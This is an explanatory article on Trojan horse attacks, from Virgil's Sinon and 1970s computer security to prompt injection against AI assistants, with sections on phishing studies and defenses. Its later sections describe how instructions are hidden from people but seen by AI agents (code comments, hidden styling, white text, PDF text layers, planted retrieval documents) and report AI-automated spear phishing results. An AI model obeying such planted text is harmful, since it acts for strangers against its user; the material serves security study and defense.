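# Trojan horse attacks on AI systems and their human operators

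## The Trojan horse from Troy to early computing and AI

A Trojan horse is something that a target accepts because it looks useful or harmless, but that hides a harmful function. The name comes from the Greek legend of soldiers who entered the besieged city of Troy inside a wooden horse. Programmers have used the name since at least 1971 for software that does what its user wants while secretly doing something else. In the 2020s the same kind of attack spread to artificial intelligence (AI). An attacker can sometimes misuse an AI assistant without breaking into the computer it runs on, by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that the assistant later reads.

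Attackers also target people. In security, social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money instead of breaking a technical control. Most Trojan horses require some social engineering because somebody has to decide to let them in, and the original at Troy relied on it heavily.

### The horse and the liar

The *Iliad*, Homer's poem about the Trojan War, ends before the city falls and does not mention the horse. In the *Odyssey*, a bard at a feast tells the horse's story in part of a song. In his version, the Trojans drag the horse to their citadel themselves, then sit around it arguing over whether to cut it open, throw it off the rocks or keep it as an offering to the gods. No Greek advises them. Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy note in the Dickinson College Commentaries (2024) that neither Homeric epic describes the destruction of Troy in full.

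The version most people know comes from the Roman poet Virgil, in *The Aeneid Book II*, which A. S. Kline translated in 2002. Virgil wrote some seven centuries after Homer and, according to the *Commentary on Vergil's Aeneid, Volume 1*, took the horse, the liar Sinon and the death of the priest Laocoön from earlier writers.

After a failed ten-year siege, the Greeks build an enormous horse of fir planks, fill it with armed men and spread the rumour that it is a religious offering. Their fleet then sails away, but only as far as Tenedos, an island within sight of the shore. The Trojans think the war is over, so they open the gates and walk around the empty camp.

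The Trojans disagree about the horse. Thymoetes wants it on the citadel, while Capys and some others want to push it into the sea, burn it or bore into its belly. Laocoön runs down from the citadel and warns that there are soldiers inside, or that it is a machine for getting over the walls, or that it is some other trick. "I'm afraid of Greeks even those bearing gifts," he says, and throws his spear into its flank. The horse rings hollow. Troy's defences have nearly worked at this point, because a sceptic has guessed right and his test has produced evidence for his suspicion.

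Sinon undoes all this. He is a young Greek who lets Trojan shepherds capture him, knowing that they may kill him. He begins his lie by admitting that he is Greek, which does him little harm. He then claims a connection to a scandal the Trojans may have heard of, the unjust killing of a Greek named Palamedes, so that the part of his story they can check is true. Halfway through, he stops and tells them they may as well execute him now, and they urge him to go on. He says the Greeks had chosen him as a human sacrifice and that he escaped the night before they sailed. The Trojans pity him. King Priam has him untied, tells him he is one of them now, and asks what the horse is for.

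Priam is relying on Sinon, the attacker's agent, to explain the horse. Sinon says that the Greeks stole a sacred statue from Troy, offended the goddess Minerva and built the horse to make amends. He says they deliberately made it too big for the gates. If the Trojans damage it, Troy will fall, but if they bring it into the citadel, they will one day carry the war to Greece. The horse's size should have worried the Trojans, but Sinon uses it as evidence for his story. He also makes inspecting the horse, which would expose the trick, a sacrilege with a terrible penalty.

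Two serpents then come out of the sea and kill Laocoön and his sons. The crowd concludes that the goddess has punished him for throwing his spear at the horse. The Trojans breach their own wall, put wheels under the horse and haul it in. It sticks four times on the threshold, and weapons clatter inside it each time, but they keep pulling. That night Sinon lets the soldiers out, and they kill the watchmen and join the rest of the army at the open gates.

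Virgil's narrator, the Trojan survivor Aeneas, complains that false tears defeated a city that had withstood ten years of war and a thousand ships. The complaint is fair, because without Sinon's lies the Trojans might well have thrown the suspicious horse into the sea. The attack combined social engineering with a hidden payload (the part that does the damage), and the social engineering got the defenders to move the payload past their own wall. The Trojans had a correct warning, backed by a physical test, but they gave more weight to a stranger's explanation and to what looked like a sign from heaven. They have some excuse, since the gods in the poem really are against them.

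### A text editor as a gift

In October 1972 the US Air Force received *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study of how to protect computers that many people use at once. Earlier machines had served one user at a time, so the staff could isolate each job. Time-sharing machines held different people's programs in memory together, and only the operating system, which controls the machine, kept them apart. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share such computers. The study concluded that virtually none of the systems then in use offered any protection against a user who deliberately tried to get round the controls.

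The first appendix of the second volume catalogues ways to attack a system. Most of them exploit a mistake or a shortcut in the system's design. In one, which Anderson called scavenging, a program requests a large work area and reads whatever the previous user left there, sometimes including passwords. Another gets around the usual limit of three login attempts. On several systems, a user who interrupted the error message at the right moment could try again without the failed attempt being counted. A designer who finds such a fault can in principle repair it.

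The entry headed "Trojan Horse" describes an attacker who writes a program so useful that the computer's operators (in 1972, the staff who ran the machine) will use it even though they had no control over how it was made. Anderson's ideal "gift" is a text editor, because an editor must open people's files to do its job. While doing so, it can also record the user's name and password, or copy the file to a place where the attacker can read it. This requires no fault in the operating system, because the user asked the editor to open the file.

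For this reason, Anderson wrote, the attack bypasses whatever other security controls most systems have. It targets "the procedural controls surrounding the use of a system", meaning the human rules about who may install a program, where it may come from and who looks at it first. He thought it could succeed only where those rules were lax, which he said was true of too many systems, including some where security seemed very important. In the "clandestine code change", a similar attack in the catalogue, the attacker exploits the same weakness by sending the staff a rigged operating system update that looks legitimate, which they then install. Attackers use both methods to leave behind a trap door, now more often called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

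A footnote in the report credits D. J. Edwards with identifying the attack. Daniel Edwards was a computer security researcher at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The catalogue entry for *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards* (2013) credits him with introducing the term "Trojan horse" to the field, and the *Trojan horse* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, also names him as the coiner.

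Who first used the term in print is less clear. *History of chown semantics* (Walden, 2014), a message to a mailing list on Unix history, reproduces a page of the Unix manual dated 3 November 1971, eleven months before Anderson's report. The page describes a command that gives a file to another user. On Unix, a program file can be marked to run with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. The manual forbids giving such files away because otherwise "one could create Trojan Horses able to misuse other's files". It doesn't explain the term, so readers were presumably expected to know it. This does not refute Edwards's claim, as he may have been using the phrase in conversation for years, but the 1972 report, often the earliest source people cite, cannot be the first use.

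Bishop later gave a tidier definition in *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*, a 1991 Dartmouth College report. A Trojan horse performs a stated function while secretly performing another, unstated and usually undesirable one. A virus differs in that it copies itself into other programs. Bishop also explained why ordinary access controls do so little against either. The malicious part runs with the rights of the person who started the program, and the operating system cannot distinguish which actions that person intended. The developer's own tools can also carry the hidden function. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed this with a rigged compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software). Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, traced the idea to their own 1974 Air Force report.

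Bishop's report warned about some "smart" terminals of the time, the screens and keyboards through which people used a shared computer. Certain sequences of characters made these terminals send text on the screen back to the computer, which treated it as a command from the user. An attacker who got those characters into a file or a message could therefore issue commands in the name of whoever displayed it. Bishop advised people with powerful accounts to avoid such terminals or, failing that, never to read electronic mail on them. Language models have a similar weakness, because they too can act on text that the user only wanted to read. A manufacturer could remove this behavior from a terminal, but it is much harder to remove from language models, which are meant to read text and act on it.

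### Language models, context windows and agents

A language model is an AI system that reads a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train a model on a very large body of text and then train it further so that it continues a question with a useful answer and a request with an attempt to carry it out. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models.

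The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. In the leading models, it holds hundreds of thousands of words. The model can also use what it learned in training, but anything specific to the task, such as a customer's order or yesterday's conversation, has to be in the context window.

Several parties contribute to that window. The business that deploys the model usually puts a system prompt at the top, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. An airline might instruct the model to answer questions about flights, stay polite and never promise a refund. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies come next, and documents, search results or web pages may follow. The software inserts markers showing who supplied each part, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. The model still receives all of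 it as one long sequence of tokens.

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. For example, a model cannot open a mailbox itself, but it can write a request for the ten latest messages. Ordinary software detects the request, fetches the messages and places their text in the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, so that it can act (send email, run code, buy things) as well as answer. An agent may repeat this process many times for one task, reading each result and choosing the next step, possibly without anyone checking the steps in between.

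An AI system's operator is the person who uses or supervises it and approves its actions. The term is ambiguous, because in some company documents it means the business that deploys the model.

Tools change the security problem in two ways. First, they expose the model to text from strangers. A chatbot without tools mostly reads what its user and its deployer have written, but an agent with a browser or a mailbox also reads web pages, which anyone can publish, and messages, which anyone with the address can send. Second, tools let the model's output take effect without a person acting on it. A person can ignore a foolish sentence from a chatbot, but an agent may send money before anyone has read its output.

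### The naming of prompt injection

In September 2022 many applications of language models simply pasted the user's text below a fixed instruction written by the developer, such as a request to translate the following text into French. That month Riley Goodside, who was experimenting publicly with OpenAI's model GPT-3, showed that a user could include a sentence telling the model to forget about translating and write something else, and GPT-3 often did so. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about these examples on his blog on 12 September and named the problem prompt injection.

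Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a web form, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Both attacks work because software joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. Databases have a dependable remedy, which is to send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison wrote within days that he knew of no equivalent for language models.

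Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows a planted instruction, which an attacker has put into content the model will read. Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the user typed the instruction. The attacker is then the user, and the victim is usually the business behind the application, whose chatbot produces embarrassing output or reveals its system prompt. If the chatbot has no tools, that is often the only damage.

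In indirect prompt injection, the instruction reaches the model through outside content rather than from the user. *Not what you've signed up for*, a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, gave the first systematic account of it. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, but places text where an application will fetch it for an unsuspecting user, who becomes the victim. The researchers demonstrated this on test applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Text on a prepared page could make the chatbot try to get personal information from the user. The paper also classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud and the spread of malicious software. The term and the paper predate today's agents, and the models studied have since been replaced, but the distinction between direct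 and indirect injection is still used.

Some planted instructions are hidden from people who read the same content. Attackers don't always need to hide them, because few people read a newsletter to the end, while an AI assistant does.

A planted instruction is an unusual Trojan horse because it may be a polite sentence in plain English with no code in it. Anderson's text editor contained malicious code, which an expert with enough time could in principle find by going through the program. A planted instruction also combines two roles that were separate at Troy, where Sinon persuaded the Trojans to let the horse in and the soldiers inside it did the damage. The same few lines of text must both persuade the target and specify the harm.

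### An inbox with one message from an attacker

An office manager might ask an AI assistant to summarise her inbox every morning. One day, nineteen of her twenty new messages are genuine, but the other is from an attacker and looks like a supplier's notice about new opening hours. Near the bottom, the attacker has included a sentence asking any AI system that processes the message to end its summary by recommending tulips.

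She types her request, and the software places it in the context window below the system prompt. The model calls the mail tool, which returns the twenty messages, and the software adds their full text to the window. The window now contains two requests about how to write the summary, one from the office manager and one from the attacker. Ideally, the model treats the attacker's sentence as part of the message's content, and perhaps mentions that the notice includes an odd request to AI systems. If the model follows that sentence instead, it ends the summary with a remark about tulips.

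The office manager has made no mistake that a security course would have taught her to avoid. She didn't click a link or open an attachment. She hasn't even opened the message, because her assistant reads her messages for her. If the tulips appear in the summary, she can't easily tell which of the twenty messages they came from, or that they came from a message at all.

The tulips are harmless, but an attacker could just as well ask for a copy of the latest invoice. If the assistant can send mail as well as read it, it could send the invoice from the office manager's own account. In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy named this situation the "confused deputy", in which a legitimate program is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. An assistant that can only read mail could not send the invoice, but it could still falsely tell the office manager that the supplier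 has changed its bank details.

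## How people are deceived, and which protections work

An attacker who wants a company to pay money into the wrong account can write directly to the office manager instead of going through the company's AI assistant. Criminals used this fraud on people long before AI assistants existed, and it tends to follow the same course.

### The course of an attack

The attacker starts by researching the company. Its website lists its staff and their jobs, a supplier's press release mentions a contract, and the director has posted photographs from a trade fair in Singapore. The attacker can use these details to work out who pays the bills, whose instructions that person follows, and when the director will be hard to reach.

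He then needs a false identity and a story. He might write as the supplier's accounts department, from a web address one letter different from the real one, and say that the supplier has changed banks. The request should be routine. Updating a supplier's details is part of the office manager's job, and she has done it before for suppliers who really had changed banks.

Finally, the attacker pressures the employee so that she doesn't check. He says the invoice is overdue, the next delivery is on hold and the director wants the matter settled today. Secrecy works as well as haste, because an employee who thinks a deal is confidential has a reason not to mention it to a colleague. Sinon did much the same at Troy when he made it a sacrilege to inspect the horse.

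Many of these attacks begin with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password, open a file or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient.

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid criminals about $25 million. The employee had received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. The attackers then held a video call using deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices, to impersonate the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee recognised them, stopped suspecting phishing and sent the money. CNN reported the case in February 2024 and identified the firm that May.

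The employee was right to be suspicious, as Laocoön was. But the employee then relied on seeing familiar faces, a check the attackers had prepared for. The fraud came to light only when the employee checked with head office, after the money had gone.

### The principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who spent time undercover among salespeople, gave the best-known account of why people agree to such requests in his 1984 book *Influence*. People tend to obey those who seem to have rank or expertise (authority). They want a thing more when it is about to run out (scarcity), and they feel obliged to return a favour, even an unrequested one (reciprocity). They agree more readily to requests from people they like (liking), and once they have agreed to something small, they try to stay consistent with it (commitment). When unsure, they copy what others are doing (social proof).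 In 2016 Cialdini added unity, the readiness to help somebody from one's own group, such as a relative or a fellow graduate. Researchers have since tried several of these principles on language models.

Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, drew up their own list of seven principles by studying con artists. Wilson was one of the team behind *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that secretly filmed hundreds of real scams on unsuspecting people and then returned their money. Three of the principles resemble Cialdini's. Social compliance corresponds to his principle of authority. In one scam, a presenter posing as a policeman told a jeweller that he needed a necklace and some cash as evidence, and the jeweller handed them over and thanked him. The herd principle corresponds to social proof. In a street card game, for example, most of the people crowding round to bet are accomplices.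 The time principle is close to scarcity, since people under a deadline stop weighing their options and fall back on a rule of thumb.

The other four are distraction, kindness, need and greed, and dishonesty. People who are busy getting what they want don't notice anything else. People also help strangers who have done nothing for them. Somebody who desperately needs money for an operation finds it hard to question an offer of money. The victim's own dishonesty helps the attacker mostly after the attack, because victims who have done something shameful or illegal keep quiet about it. Stajano and Wilson mention the employee who installs a Trojan horse advertised as free pornography. He has good reason not to help the investigators, even if the whole company network is at risk, so Stajano and Wilson suggest that employers consider promising such people discretion and immunity.

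A company can't use either list to predict which of its employees an attacker will fool, or how often. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that their material began as a television show, not a controlled experiment, and they attach little importance to the exact principles. A single fraud can also use several principles at once, as the Arup call did with a senior officer, a group of colleagues who seemed to agree, and a secret to keep.

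Stajano and Wilson have more useful advice for system designers, which is to expect people to act in the ways attackers exploit and to build systems that stay secure when they do. Victims are behaving as they normally do, usually with good results. Offices would get little done if nobody obeyed the finance director or did favours for strangers. Employers and banks also train people into the habits that attackers exploit. Stajano and Wilson describe a bank whose security department tells customers never to click links in emails, while its marketing department sends them emails full of links.

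### Lost drives on a campus

In April 2015, eight students left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign while pretending to tie their shoelaces. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, calls such a drive "a physical Trojan horse" because the finder carries it inside and plugs it in. The drives held no malicious code. When someone opened a file, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the event. The file also explained the study and offered $10 for answering a survey.

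People took 290 of the drives, or 98%, and opened files on 135, or 45%. The paper therefore gives the attack's success rate as 45% to 98%. The upper figure assumes that everyone who took a drive also plugged it in, which is unknown. Even the lower figure is high, and the first finder connected a drive within six minutes.

The team also varied the drives' appearance to find out whether people acted from kindness or self-interest. Finders opened files on 53% of the drives with keys attached, 50% of those marked "confidential", 50% of those that promised exam solutions and 45% of the plain ones. They opened files on only 29% of the drives with a return address, perhaps because a helpful finder could return those without looking inside. With about 60 drives of each kind, though, even that difference could be due to chance.

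In the survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. The files people opened didn't fully match these answers. Several kinds of drive held both holiday photographs and a CV, the obvious place to look for an owner's address, but nearly half of the finders opened a photograph first. Most respondents had taken no precautions, and one who had considered the danger trusted his MacBook to protect him.

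### Phishing emails by experts and by AI

Leaving USB drives around a campus takes time, as does writing a convincing email to one person, so attackers used to reserve spear phishing for valuable targets and send everyone else the same crude message.

Language models can now automate spear phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of phishing email on 101 participants. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link, while emails written by human experts got 54%. An AI tool that looked up each person, compiled a profile and wrote the message without help also got 54%, and with some human help it got 56%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), adds that 88% of the tool's profiles were accurate.

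Each group had about 25 people, so a single click changes a group's result by four percentage points. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the AI did slightly better or slightly worse than the experts. The gap between either one and the arbitrary emails is much too large to come from a few chance clicks.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a later, far bigger test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sending phishing emails to 7,741 staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular awareness training. Their software started with only an email address and searched the web. Small language models on the team's own hardware then picked out the information about that person, condensed it into a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote the email.

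About 4% of the staff who received a generic email clicked, whether a person or an AI had written it. The click rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for 100 emails that a researcher personalised by hand. He had the same information as the models and spent seven minutes on each target, five on research and two on writing. The software took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents per email.

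The paper's claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate probably overstates the effect a little. Only people with some information online could receive a personalised email, while most of those who got a generic one had none, and people with an online presence may click more whichever email they get. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group.

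Other features of the study more likely made the result too low. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. To protect privacy, the researchers used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, although ChatGPT compiled better profiles in a brief trial with volunteers. An attacker has no such restrictions and could use one of the leading models of 2026. The small models may also explain the odd finding that staff with the most information online clicked least, at 6.3% compared with more than 12% for the others. When given a lot of material, the models paraphrased it and wrote vaguer emails.

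Such emails are hard to filter out because they read like ordinary correspondence. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Language models may be better filters. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms, although even a few are a nuisance in an office that receives thousands of genuine messages a day.

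### Training

Many employers respond by requiring staff to take a yearly training course. Many of them also use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining the mistake. Early studies, most of which used volunteers in laboratories, found that people learned from embedded training, but large workplace trials have been much less encouraging.

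Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, while the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half went on to click 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, so the training seems to have increased clicking. One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed that a security system had just caught a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and the company never required anyone to read the training page.

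*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation. For eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, a bare error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

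The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who didn't click until the eighth email.

More than half of the visits to the training material ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such benefit. The compulsory yearly course made no detectable difference. Employees who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as those more than a year behind.

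When training helps, it may work mainly as a reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,554 employees with three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. A short notice that threatened consequences for future failures worked as well as the training material. Neither compulsory training for the most susceptible employees nor rewards for reporting suspicious emails brought a significant improvement. Interviews with 25 of the employees suggested that they already knew about phishing but had been too busy to notice it.

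The design of the training page may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake-email campaigns that a research university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. Those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking. After allowing for this, the study estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email could largely remove this effect, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse.

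The companies that sell training reject the general conclusion. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's yearly course, replied to the San Diego trial in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* He called such studies limited and said they never test what KnowBe4 recommends, which is training and fake emails at least once a month. He also argued that phishing emails get past every technical defence, so staff need to recognise them. He admitted he was biased. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* states that 33.2% of employees are likely to fall for phishing before training, and KnowBe4 puts the figure after a year of continuous training at 4.2%. By contrast, Proofpoint, whose platform the hospital used for its fake emails, called the San Diego results predictable from what scientists know about learning.

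Grimes is right that some phishing will always reach people, but his company's figures are weak evidence because they have no control group. In the San Diego trial, the click rate varied from 2% to 31% depending solely on which email was sent. A company can therefore record a large improvement over a year, even if its training has no effect, by sending emails in the twelfth month that are slightly easier to recognize as phishing than those in the first. His point about frequency only partly applies to the San Diego trial, because the hospital sent fake emails every month but trained only the people who clicked.

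Even a real improvement of 1.7 points helps a defender little, because an attacker often needs only one person to click. Suppose an attacker writes to twenty colleagues and each has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. There is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one clicks. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the attacker still gets at least one click 82% of the time. Ariana Mirian, one of the San Diego researchers, told the local broadcaster KPBS (2025) that it might be better to build more effective security into workplace computer systems.

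### Warnings and a button for reporting

Warnings were one of two simpler measures that did well in the 2021 trial. The company put a warning at the top of some of its fake phishing emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. The third of employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the third who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion was not significantly better than the short one. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a real filter also marks genuine messages and people get used to ignoring its warnings. In the trial, the new warnings appeared only on fake phishing emails, so employees could learn that a warning meant a test.

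The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a firm of 1,000, the firm would get between 8 and 25 reports. One alert employee may be enough to warn everybody else. Over the last five months of the trial, the reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to examine. Such a button is less useful against an attacker who writes a different email to each person or needs only five minutes.

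### Login methods tied to the genuine site

A password works for whoever types it in, so an employee who enters one on a fake login page gives the attacker all he needs to log in. One-time codes, sent by text message or generated by a phone app, protect less than they seem to. The attacker can request the code on the fake page too, and use software to pass it to the real site within seconds, while it is still valid.

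Security keys and passkeys, which follow a standard called FIDO2, leave the employee with no login secret to give away. A security key is a small device that plugs into the computer, and a passkey does the same job from inside a phone or laptop. When the employee registers with a website, the device creates two matching numbers. It sends the "public key" to the site, keeps the "private key" and records the web address they belong to.

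At each login, the site sends a new random number. The browser gives the device the address of the page that is actually open, and the device looks for a private key belonging to that address. If it finds one, it uses the key to sign the random number and the address together. Only the private key can produce this signature, but the site can check it with the public key.

On a lookalike site, the device finds no key for the address, so it signs nothing. This works even if the page convinces the employee, because she doesn't have to judge the address and knows no secret she could type in or read out over the phone. Passing on a random number from the genuine site doesn't help the attacker either, because a signature made on his page would cover the wrong address and the genuine site would reject it.

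The internet company Cloudflare reported on its blog in August 2022 that at least 76 of its employees had received text messages the previous month with a link to a copy of the company's login page. Three of them typed in their passwords. The page then asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare's staff use security keys instead, and the attackers did not get in. Twilio, a communications company, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time, and the attackers reached some of its customers' data.

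The protection covers little beyond the login. Malicious software already running on the employee's computer can use the open session once she has logged in. Many sites offer a weaker way in for people who have lost their key, and an attacker can try that, or ring the help desk and pretend to be a locked-out employee. He can also persuade her to grant an app access to her mailbox while she is logged in. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what each account can reach, as well as strengthening the login. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind their study, advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually take over some accounts.

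A secure login does not stop the rightful user from doing what an attacker asks. Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. They did not need to, because an Arup employee made the payments.

### Calling back and asking a second person

Payments therefore need a check of their own, such as calling back on a known number. An employee who receives a request for money or a change of bank details calls the supposed sender on a number the company already has on file, never on one from the message. The attacker supplied the email address, video call link and phone number in the message but not the number on file, so the call reaches the real supplier or finance director, however well the attacker can imitate their voice.

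A question that only the real person can answer serves a similar purpose. Bloomberg reported that in July 2024 a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked another Ferrari executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

Call-backs can fail if an attacker gets a false phone number into the supplier file first and sends the new bank details a few weeks later, so a change of number needs checking too. The more common failure is probably that nobody makes the call. The attacker has said that the matter is urgent and secret, and it takes some nerve to ring the finance director and check that the request really came from her. Stajano and Wilson argue that an organisation must let staff challenge authority if it expects them to check, and must not hold them liable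 for obeying a fraudster if it expects unquestioning obedience. It helps to require a call for every payment above a certain sum, because then nobody needs to feel insulted by it.

Many companies also require a second approver for large payments. If an attacker can deceive each approver one time in ten, and their judgements are independent, he deceives both only one time in a hundred, but in practice their judgements are seldom independent. A second approver who sees only a payment form with a trusted colleague's name on it will probably sign, and somebody who approves an AI agent's actions from the agent's own account of them can make much the same mistake. At Arup, a second approver on the same video call would have seen the same familiar faces. She would have had a better chance of stopping the payment if she had stayed off the call and phoned the financial officer in Britain herself.

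## How planted instructions reach an AI system

The office manager could have found the sentence about tulips by reading the supplier's notice to the end. But a person and an AI system often get different versions of the same page, so an attacker can also make the sentence invisible to her while her AI assistant still receives it.

### The page and the text behind it

A web page arrives as a file of words and code. The code sets the size, colour and position of the words, and whether they appear at all. The browser uses it to draw, or render, the page, and a person sees only the result. Software that prepares a page for a language model often skips rendering. It extracts the words and drops the styling, which would only fill up the context window. Words that the styling had hidden then look the same as the rest.

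PDFs, the usual format for contracts, CVs and research papers, can also contain text that readers don't see. A PDF can have a text layer, which lets people search the document, copy from it or have it read aloud. This layer doesn't have to match the visible page. In *Invisible Ink* (2025), a talk for the PDF Association, the software engineer Felix Wermelinger pointed out that invisible content is widespread in PDFs and has ordinary uses. For example, a scanned contract is only a picture, so scanning software adds an invisible copy of the words to make it searchable. A company that rejected every file with invisible text would therefore reject many legitimate ones.

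### A council page with six instructions

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, published a fake council web page about bin collections (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). The page gave the collection days and a price of £52 a year, and it also contained six instructions to AI systems. He hid five of them, one each in a comment in the page's code, a block that the styling switched off, white text on a white background, an image's written description, and an element one pixel in size. The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. One instruction was to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, and another was to tell him that the subscription was free.

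When his agents fetched the page, a program called a text extractor kept only what counted as page text. This removed the two instructions in the comment and the image description. The other four reached the model alongside the collection days, with nothing to mark them as different. The extractor selects text by its place in the code, whether or not a person could see it.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time he got the right prices and days, and a list of the four instructions, marked as untrusted text. He checked afterwards and found that the agents had carried out none of them. This is one author's test of one page on his own system, and he doesn't rely on the result, because the next page will have different wording.

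*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites an experiment on 280 web pages in which Verma and Yadav put instructions in places such as metadata and screen-reader labels. The instructions changed between 15% and 29% of the AI summaries, depending on the model. A website can also try to recognise visiting AI agents and send them a different page from the one people get. A person who opens the page to check it will then find nothing wrong, even in the code.

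### A quiz with an invisible problem

A model may act on some of the planted text in a file and ignore the rest. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asking each for a complete answer sheet. The quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and instructions for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

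Both assistants correctly solved the sixth problem, and neither visibly complied with the other requests. Both acknowledged in their answer sheets that the problem was missing from the visible quiz. Codex even wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content and not as instructions.

The user had asked for answers to a quiz, and whoever wrote the hidden text was able to add to that task. The equation didn't look like an order to an AI system because it looked like another part of the work the user had requested. The assistants still have a reasonable defence, since a problem missing from the printed page could be a printing error, and they disclosed what they had done. Howard's test was also the work of one author, with a single run for each assistant on each version, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

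### Where strangers can leave text

Anyone who can write a public review, post a comment or send a calendar invitation can plant instructions, according to the summary of *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a set of tests presented at a 2026 conference.

Email and calendar invitations reach the victim directly. An assistant that looks up tomorrow's meetings will read the description of each one, including those that strangers proposed. An attacker can also write an email that contains one message for the person and another for the assistant.

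Instructions planted in shared documents take longer to work but can affect more people. Many companies connect their assistant to an internal collection of files. When an employee asks a question, software searches the collection and pastes the most relevant passages into the context window. A planted document can therefore sit unnoticed until somebody asks about its subject. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which a few prepared documents in a large collection reliably changed the answers to chosen questions.

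Coding agents read the comments in a program, which programmers write for each other and which have no effect when the program runs. They also read the introductory files and manuals that come with other people's software. Saxton came across two real examples of text openly addressed to AI readers, one in an introductory file and one in a vendor's documentation. The vendor told any AI system to fetch an index first, which was probably meant to be helpful. Descriptions of plugins and tools also enter the context window.

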